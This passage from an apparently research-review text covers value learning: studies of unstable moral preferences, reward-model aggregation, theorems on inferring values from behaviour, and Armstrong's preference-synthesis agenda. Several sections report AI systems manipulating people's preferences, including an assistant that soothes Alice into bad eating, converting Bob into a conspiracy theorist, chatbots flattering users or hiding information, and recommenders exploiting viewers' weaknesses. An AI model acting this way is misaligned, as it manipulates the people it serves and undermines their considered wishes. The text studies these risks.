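When someone gives a different answer a week later, a value learner should presumably respect the new answer if they have changed their mind, but not if they were just tired. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to tell these cases apart by asking people repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

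Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. There were up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, each with 60 choices. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

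Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable on choices they found difficult, and took this as evidence that the changes were more than random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern for someone with fixed preferences, because random errors change the answer most often when two options are nearly equal.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then checked how well the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. Splitting people at the median on both measures produced four groups:

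| Answers to repeated choices | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more features at first, then fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with shifting weights |

The third group looks like people with steady principles and noisy answers, and the fourth might include people who changed their principles. But noisy answers can also make the models disagree, because each was fitted to only 60 choices. The two kinds of instability tended to occur in the same people, with a correlation of 0.65.

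Even the orderly pattern in the first two groups is ambiguous. People who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them, in which case a learner should trust their later answers. They may equally have been tired and taken shortcuts, which would make their earlier answers better evidence. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even from several sessions, cannot show which explanation is right, and that future studies should also ask people for their reasons.

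The instability made people harder to predict. For models trained on one person's choices, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher in the fourth group than in the first. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the fourth group also got worse as more choices went by after training. The study covered only days, and its participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, so it is weak evidence about how often people's deeper moral views change.

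### How a reward model combines conflicting answers

A developer who cannot separate these causes may train on all the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the reward model then learns. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes differences between raters and things that vary within one person, such as mood, the day of the week or a passing error of judgement.

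They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that is essentially an option's average probability of winning a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Suppose someone rates three kinds of reply over ten days. They love long answers when they have time to read them, which is on six days out of ten, and otherwise find them useless. With utilities taken from an example in the paper, the result is:

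| | Days 1–6 | Days 7–9 | Day 10 | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Short answer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Stock answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

The long answer beats each of the others on six days, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The short answer beats the long one on four days and the stock answer on nine, so it wins 65%. (The paper's formula also counts each option's tie with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.) The reward model's ranking follows the Borda count, which measures how often an option wins but not by how much. It therefore ranks the short answer first, although the long answer is worth more than twice as much on average and wins most of their direct comparisons.

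The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Without the stock answer, the long answer wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and comes first, so removing the lowest-ranked option reverses the order of the other two. Most participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment endorsed a rule that their own choices should not show a similar effect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, apart from some unusual forms of noise. But they showed that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the ranking by average utility in every case. Suppose reply A is always worth 0, and reply B is worth 3 on half of days and −1 on the rest, so B is better on average. If B were instead worth 1 on half of days and −3 on the rest, it would be worse on average. The person chooses B exactly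 half the time in both cases, so the comparison data are identical.

Averaging utilities also requires someone to decide that a 10 on a free day and a 3 on a busy day belong on the same scale. Comparisons can't establish this, because utilities have no natural zero or unit.

The researchers' partial remedy is a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained it on only one kind of judgement, the reply itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they trained it on both kinds without labelling them, the figure fell to 53%. Developers can use a drop like this to detect that something is missing from the data, but not to decide how to weigh one context against another.

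### Preferences that the AI itself changes

In all these studies, the preferences shifted for reasons unrelated to the system being trained. But a system that talks to someone for months may itself change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

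To analyse such cases, the researchers extend the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In that model, the AI takes an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The researchers add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, meaning everything that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

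A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. The best policy according to θ is the one with the highest expected total of *R*<sub>θ</sub> over all steps. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. Once converted, he always wants to see them and scores each further exposure at +100, so no policy is best for both versions of him. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, and an AI could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it.

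Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converting Bob pays off by the third step |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays off at once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks in the person's starting views, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
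| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person improve on those views, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the AI does not alter how their evaluations develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring the future | It still rewards clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
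| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to know which is correct, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Several of these objectives resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise total engagement roughly optimise real-time reward. Standard RLHF roughly optimises final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter users or hide information from them.

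The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, considers only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every reachable θ. It then selects one that cannot be improved according to one θ without becoming worse according to another. This protects Bob from conversion, but it also gives a veto to the converted Bob, who would exist only if the AI had manipulated him. ParetoUD could therefore rule out actions that the actual Bob would welcome.

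The eight failures occur in small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice. They still pose a serious difficulty for value learning. The researchers assumed that the AI already knew all the reward functions and how its actions would change them, so better data would not help. The mathematics also does not determine which version of a person should count. If Bob's numbers described a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers may have to settle for acceptable compromises, as people do when they help friends without a theory of whose preferences count.

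The safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes building a utility function from a person's preferences at a single moment. This avoids the problem, but someone still has to pick the moment.

### Governing the influence

Users might try to protect themselves by controlling what they reveal. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to engage with a recommendation and whose impulsive side decides for how long. A platform that maximises engagement will keep recommending tempting content unless the user turns it down often enough, which means giving up some enjoyment now. In the model, only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the rest end up serving the platform's goal. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, makes the platform considerably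 easier to steer. This approach assumes that the user's deliberate side has fixed interests, but Bob's would change along with the rest of him.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so designers should govern it. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it, which makes it likely to recommend doing nothing in practice. In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants to goals, commitments and values. The AI's actions can change these layers and the person's beliefs, and so can the way it presents information. The AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints:

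- Conflict between the layers must stay below a set limit.
- The person must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when looking back at the end.
- The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

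Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences". That term usually means a person's preferences about which preferences to have, but here the designer imposes the constraints, whether or not the user agrees with them.

The constraints partly compensate for one another. A converted Bob might look back with satisfaction, so the second constraint alone would not protect him, but the limits on influence and false beliefs might. The framework still assumes that a person has a true level of well-being over a whole course of events, even if nobody can observe it directly. Ambitious value learning began with much the same question of whether such a thing exists and is unique.

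The paper states that its five constraints are not uniquely correct, and it leaves open the limits, the baseline and the way to measure how far preferences have moved. These choices can determine whether an AI meets the constraints. For example, an AI tutor that transforms a pupil's interests could stay within the limit if the baseline is a human tutor who would have changed them in much the same way, but the same lessons might exceed the limit if the baseline is no tutoring.

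## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's values

The studies described so far used samples of behaviour, such as a few dozen choices or two weeks of answers, so value learners might just need more data. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open.

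The table already predicts the person perfectly, so it cannot be improved in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate. To do better than the person, a machine needs information about which entries are mistakes, and the table does not contain it. The assumption that people aim for the best route and occasionally make mistakes is roughly right for driving across town. Christiano doubts that anything so simple would work for designing a city or running a company, and suspects that a full description of human error would be as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour.

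*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that every possible set of wants is consistent with everything a person does or would do.

### Policies, planners and rewards

In the proof, a person's policy, written π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward function *R* represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation from −1 to 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a short-sighted planner returns one that favours immediate reward.

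A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with the person's behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of planning would do exactly what this person does. The observer knows π completely and is looking for the pair that the person actually has.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

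Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this proof trivial. To see what it allows, take a person who makes a single choice, between tea and coffee, and picks tea. Here are four of the compatible pairs:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful machine should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
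| Anti-greedy: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Hurried: picks the nearer cup, which is tea | 0.3 | 0.8 | Coffee |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are "degenerate", and an observer can construct them for any policy, however complicated. In the indifferent pair, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, so even their slips and relapses are what they wanted. The anti-greedy pair reverses the rewards, so the person fails to get what they want at every step. The hurried pair is the kind of explanation people give for one another's behaviour, but the behaviour supports it no better than the others.

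This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can reduce by watching the agent in different environments. More observation cannot reduce this one, because π already specifies what the agent does in every environment.

The theorem also applies to people whom an AI has influenced. For example, an AI might be able to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In one compatible pair, Bob is rational throughout and conspiracy theories now satisfy him. In another, his wants have not changed, but the AI has broken his planner. Both pairs predict the same behaviour before and after the conversion. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this uncertainty can give a machine a reason to interfere. Even when it assigns a low probability to a person's new wants being genuine, creating them may raise its expected reward if satisfying them is easy and does little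 harm by the standard of the old ones.

### How badly a machine could go wrong

Even a cautious machine cannot guarantee low regret if it cannot identify the reward function. Regret is the total reward that the best policy would have earned minus the total that the machine's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

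This follows from comparing a reward function *R* with its opposite, −*R*. Let *V* be the total that the machine's policy earns under *R*. Its regret is max *V* − *V*, where max *V* is the most that any policy could earn. Under −*R*, the best policy is the one that earns the least under *R*, so the machine's regret is *V* − min *V*. The two regrets add up to max *V* − min *V*, the regret of the worst possible policy under *R*, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap between max *V* and min *V* gives the result.

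In the tea example, the two drinks' scores differ by at most 2, when one drink scores 1 and the other −1. With that gap, a machine that always serves tea has a regret of 2 if the person prefers the other drink. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever drink the person prefers, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

The bound concerns the worst case and does not show that this case is likely. Nobody seriously believes that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. But ruling this out relies on a belief about the planner, which the observer could not have learned from the behaviour.

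### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not solve the problem of inferring a person's values from their behaviour.

They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written *K*. Take any compatible pair (*p*, *R*), including the simplest one. Adding a short instruction to its program, "apply the planner to the reward", produces π. A further short instruction turns π into the indifferent planner, "return π whatever the reward", and attaches a reward of zero. If *c* is the length of the added instructions, then

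*K*(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*.

The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are just as easy to build, because "score 1 for doing what π does" and "pick the highest score" are also short instructions. All three degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation of the behaviour.

A similar argument shows that a person's behaviour is also compatible with the negative of their true reward function. The planner −*p* treats every reward function as its negative, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), and therefore −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) is compatible whenever (*p*, *R*) is, and describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs. An observer who gave both pairs equal weight would calculate an average reward of zero for everything, and a machine acting on that average would have no reason to choose one action over another.

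These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair can be written in one character and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the operations used above are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But the invented language would not help the observer identify the true pair, because its designer would already have to know it.

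Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting long running times against an explanation does not rule out the greedy pair. Its planner has to work out what π does once for every available action, but a planner with a shortcut that recognises this kind of reward and returns π directly avoids the delay. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has a very simple reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex also fails, because the observer could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

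Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that a reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to fix the exact size of every bias in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so choosing one pair adds information that the behaviour does not contain. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for getting from behaviour to values, despite thousands of years of thought about human rationality. The argument from disagreement is the strongest of these. The first argument is weaker because much of the detail about biases is already in the policy, and the last is weaker because a long failure to find a rule is only weak evidence that none exists.

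Occam's razor fails whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, choosing the simplest pair gives the wrong answer. If it is false, the reasonable pair is about as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own opposite, so simplicity does not distinguish them.

The same argument can be made about physics, where Occam's razor works well, so it may seem to prove too much. If the laws of nature replace the planner and the initial state of the universe replaces the reward, the same steps produce a degenerate "law" that outputs the whole of history from nothing. Physicists can tolerate rival explanations of the same history because all of them predict the same events. Compatible planner-reward pairs also predict the same behaviour, but they can have completely different implications for what a machine should do for the person.

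### Looking inside the person

The shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might work by storing goals and planning to reach them. If so, an observer who could read the program might find the goals, even though the behaviour alone does not reveal them.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds two kings. The shared cards include a third king and two tens, so she can lose only if her opponent holds the other two tens. He has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

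If she were a computer program, we could settle the question by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from her opponent's manner and call if it was below half. But this works only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no labelled variables. With a real player, we would normally find out what she wanted by watching her play other hands, such as one in which she knew her opponent's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we can do this only because we already assume a great deal about how people's wants show in their actions.

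There may also be no goals to find. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, his best guess is something like "reproductive success", which people do not want a machine to maximise for them.

### Why coherent values would not solve the problem

The proof applies even to people with coherent preferences. Suppose someone satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and pursues their utility function without mistakes. A correct answer then exists, but an observer who does not already know that the person is rational is left with the same compatible pairs as before, including one in which the person wants the opposite and always fails. The theorem therefore shows that the problem fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition for everyone.

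The theorem shows only that a person's behaviour does not single out one reward function. Something else might, such as facts about the person's brain or their own considered judgements. The theorem therefore does not show that people have no values, although a LessWrong discussion of an early version of the result is titled *humans have no values* and includes the remark that no other agent has any either.

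Incoherence is therefore a further problem. If a person is coherent, an observer who guesses the planner correctly can hope to find the person's real values. But many of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose the safe bet and still put a higher price on the long shot. This behaviour fits one pair of planner and values in which their choices reveal what they want and their prices are mistakes, and another in which the reverse is true. For these students there may be no fact about which pair is right.

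AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* repeats Shah's point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The reward function in the greedy pair is one such function, and a wind-up toy that keeps walking into a wall maximises another.

John Broome's reply about the diner and the dessert trolley was that context belongs in the description of the outcome. This can have the same effect, because someone could use it to remove any inconsistency. For example, the person whose preferences among jobs A, B and C go in a circle is no longer inconsistent if "job A when the alternative was B" and "job A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes. With descriptions this detailed, nobody meets the same option twice, so nobody can be inconsistent.

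Broome's own solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This prevents the trick, since it is hard to see why the rejected alternative should matter to someone choosing a job. However, the observer now needs a view about which preferences are rational before describing the person's choices, and behaviour cannot supply that view.

Without a restriction of this kind, a utility function exists for everyone but gives no information about what anyone values. Maximising it would only reproduce what the person would have done anyway. In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiment, a student whose social security number pushed up their offer for a keyboard would count as having made the best possible choice. This function satisfies Hadamard's existence condition, but a machine that maximised it could never correct the person's mistakes.

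### Methods that infer biases and preferences together

The mathematics of probability shows what an observer has to add. To judge how well a reward function explains someone's behaviour, the observer needs the probability of that behaviour given the reward:

*P*(π | *R*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *P*(π | *R*, *p*) *P*(*p*).

The sum runs over all planners, and *P*(*p*) is the probability that the person has planner *p*. The observer must choose *P*(*p*) before doing the calculation. Armstrong and Mindermann call choices like this normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They infer that people share many of these assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree.

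Some assumptions about people seem too obvious to mention. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Programmers may build such assumptions into a system without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious errors" in its data.

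Several research groups have developed methods that infer a person's mistakes along with their wants. In his introduction to Armstrong's essay on the theorem, Shah asks whether machine learning could learn both at once, and answers "Not without more assumptions." The methods differ mainly in which assumptions they add.

#### Listing the biases in advance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how impatient the person is. With *k* = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. They will therefore plan to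 wait for the larger sum but take the smaller one when the day comes.

Evans and colleagues tested their program on a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to get lunch. A walker who does not foresee temptation sets out for the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in, while one who foresees it takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two days and reached the café by the long route on a third. The program calculated a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts, and could only account for the long route as a random error.

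The program's answer depends on the prior probability it assigns to random errors. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of large random errors, the inferred probability that the walker preferred the café rose above 59%.

Fifty people saw the same three routes, and 54% of them, give or take 7 points, thought the walker preferred the café. The program's estimate was similar, but both results were close to even. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because the judges may share the program's normative assumption that the walker's real preference is the undiscounted one and the pull of the nearby doughnuts is a bias. Someone else might say that the walker loves doughnuts and only likes the idea of salad. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

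#### Learning the biases from data

A list of biases can do harm if it omits the relevant one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. A program that accounted only for temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

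Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, using a neural network. They simulated twelve people moving around small maps on which seven squares carried rewards. Some people planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or too confident or cautious about where their next step would take them. Half of the twelve also made random errors.

The researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way on all similar maps. This is not enough, because an optimal person's behaviour on every map also fits someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. They then tried two further assumptions. In one version, the program received the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples and had to infer the rest. In the other, it received no true rewards. Instead, the network started out imitating an optimal planner, and training then adjusted the planner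 and the rewards together.

To score each method, the researchers worked out the best way to pursue the rewards it had inferred and measured how much true reward this would earn:

| What the method assumes about the person | Share of the possible reward earned |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational (better actions are more likely) | 79.7% |
| Same planner everywhere, true rewards known for some maps | 89.5% |
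| Same planner everywhere, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner everywhere, nothing more | 2.6% |

On new maps, the method in the last row predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, against 64% for the version that started close to optimal. But it scored the same 2.6% for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had almost nothing to do with them. Christiano described this situation, in which a more accurate model of behaviour brings the observer no closer to knowing what the person wants.

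The methods that learned the planner did better than those that assumed a fixed one, but using a neural network reduced performance. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact model of optimal planning earned 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility. But when the same person also made random errors, the exact model earned only 9%.

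The researchers knew the true rewards because they had invented them. For a real person, somebody would have to supply examples in which the reward is already known. This is easy for a game of chess, where the aim is to win, but much harder for a choice of career.

#### When a known bias helps

If the observer knows which bias a person has, the bias can make the person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole who can get rewards by taking a risk. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about which they prefer. An optimist heads for the larger one. But an observer who mistakes the optimist for a rational person will wrongly conclude that they value the reward enough to justify the danger.

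#### People who are still learning what they like

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with people whose mistakes come from inexperience, such as film viewers who try several genres before settling on thrillers. If we know only that their choices fall less and less short of the best possible, we can learn which option is best for them but nothing more about their preferences. The proof is that someone who orders tea every day might enjoy only tea, or might enjoy everything on the menu equally. Tea is a perfect choice in both cases, so no amount of watching can show which is true.

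If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, the person's occasional coffees show how much better they find tea. Once the person has learned what they like, the difference in reward between two drinks is

*R*(tea) − *R*(coffee) = (1/β) log (share of tea / share of coffee),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose they order tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%. If β is 1, tea is better by about one point. If β is 10, it is better by only a tenth of a point. If β were −1, the person would tend to pick the worse option, and coffee would be better by one point. The observer has to know β in advance, and the paper assumes that it is never negative. This assumption rules out the pair in which the person has the opposite wants.

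#### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Normative assumption | Possible error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Mistakes come from a fixed list, and the undiscounted preference is the real one | An unlisted bias looks like a want |
| Shah and colleagues, with known rewards | Someone already knows what the person wants in some tasks, and the person plans the same way in the others | The machine corrects for a bias that the person does not have in the new task |
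| Shah and colleagues, without known rewards | The person is close to optimal | A large and consistent mistake looks like a want |
| *Human irrationality* | The observer knows which bias the person has | Misplaced optimism looks like a strong desire |
| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, shrinking shortfall | The person's mistakes fade with experience | A lasting bad habit looks like the best option |
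| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Boltzmann | The person picks better options more often, to a known degree | A frequent temptation looks like a strong preference |

Many of these assumptions are sensible, and in a narrow task people can often check them by seeing whether the machine does what its user wanted. But an ambitious learner has to rely on them in situations where nobody knows the right answer.

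Science might eventually supply better assumptions about how behaviour relates to values. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that many biases are efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. If so, an observer could treat people as rational. The two object that this would be extremely hard to work out, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano accepts that enough progress in cognitive science could produce an answer, but thinks researchers are more likely to learn that the question "wasn't well defined".

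Learning people's biases first and working out their values afterwards is also risky. Gorman and Armstrong simulated video recommendation systems for users whose decision to keep watching depended partly on their preferences and partly on tricks such as cliffhangers. A system given users' preferences and their weaknesses for such tricks, and designed only to keep them watching, got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but each recommendation left them about 2.4 points worse off on average than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video best suited to each user's preferences got them to finish only 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. These figures depend on the invented model, which gives preferences and weaknesses equal influence. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning values directly is safer than learning biases and deducing values from them.

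Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that learning values directly also requires normative assumptions. They hoped that a few assumptions would be enough and that data could supply the rest. Armstrong later proposed taking many of these assumptions from the person's own judgements about their preferences.

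## Armstrong's procedure for building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong published this proposal in June 2019 as version 0.9 of a research agenda, while he was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It aims to build a single utility function from the many small, conflicting preferences one person has at one moment, a process he calls "synthesis". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he divides the work into finding the pieces of preference in someone's head and joining them. He said that finding the pieces matters more because that step defines what a preference is, though people tend to have strong opinions about the joining.

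### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring people's values from their behaviour alone, so Armstrong looks for evidence in their mental models. When people think about what to do, they picture a small part of the world and regard some versions of it as better than others. A partial preference is a comparison made inside such a model, between situations that differ in only one respect. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is a partial preference. Another of Armstrong's examples is someone who is going to the cinema and would like a friend to come. The model contains the film, the person and the presence or absence of the friend, and almost nothing else in the universe would affect it.

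People who behave identically can have different models in their heads. Reading the poker player's model would show whether she was picturing herself with her opponent's money or picturing him pleased at having won. The theorem doesn't apply to an observer who can read these models, because they contain information that no record of behaviour does.

The observer still needs the normative assumption that these internal comparisons are what count as preferences. Armstrong acknowledges this and presents the assumption as a choice that the facts do not force. He argues that people can lie about what they want and can act against it, but a liar usually knows that their words differ from their internal model. The assumption is less convincing for attitudes that people do not endorse. Most people are afraid of touching fire and happy to stay that way, but someone may be afraid of flying and wish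 they weren't. Fear on a roller coaster is a harder case, because riders do not want to be paralysed by it but would be disappointed to feel none.

### Asking for the missing preferences

At any given moment a person has one or two of these models in mind, or none, so a learner has to obtain the rest by asking or by predicting what the person would answer. But a question can create the preference it was meant to uncover, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiments suggest. Armstrong therefore restricts the learner to "one-step hypotheticals", questions that move the person only slightly from their present state of mind. He allows "Imagine that you and your family are in space" but not a long description that could talk the person into something. The learner also should not treat an answer that took a long chain of reasoning as one simple preference, because it probably combines several.

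Short questions can steer people too. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier version of Armstrong's method, gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if the description first says that lazy people can cheat, and favour it if the description first says that efficient people can optimise. In that version, Armstrong proposed averaging over the ways the person might naturally form a view, without undue influence from the AI. This requires a definition of "naturally", which he called vitally important but left for later.

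Asking about a single moment can also produce wrong answers. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today and would want oranges tomorrow. If asked today what they would want tomorrow, they will say apples, because they wrongly believe their preference will last. He regards this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period of time.

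Each partial preference also needs a weight, which measures how strong it is relative to the others. Later steps depend heavily on these weights, so errors in them matter. One reader pointed out that people have trouble using a scale consistently when the things they are rating differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and do not notice the inconsistency. A learner that relied on their answers would build this error into the weights.

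### Working out what the symbols mean

A brain has no labelled variables, so the learner also has to work out which patterns of activity mean "rich" or "I". This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, the philosophical question of how internal symbols refer to things in the world. Under the empirical test Armstrong proposes, an internal variable stands for a feature of the world if knowing the variable helps to predict the feature. The learner must not invent contrived variables, because with enough freedom it could find something in the brain that correlates with almost anything.

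In everyday life the test does not have to be very precise, because each concept has what Armstrong calls a web of connotations, the other features that normally accompany it. When those features no longer occur together, the learner can rely on the connotations instead. For example, someone who prefers "natural" products usually assumes that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and these ideas still make sense in a world where "natural" no longer does.

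A reader objected that the procedure leaves the hardest questions unanswered. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do so, but said the difficulty was one of symbol grounding, not of combining preferences. He was right about where the problem belongs, but it still has to be solved, because a machine that maximised the finished function would need an answer whenever it could create or destroy such a system.

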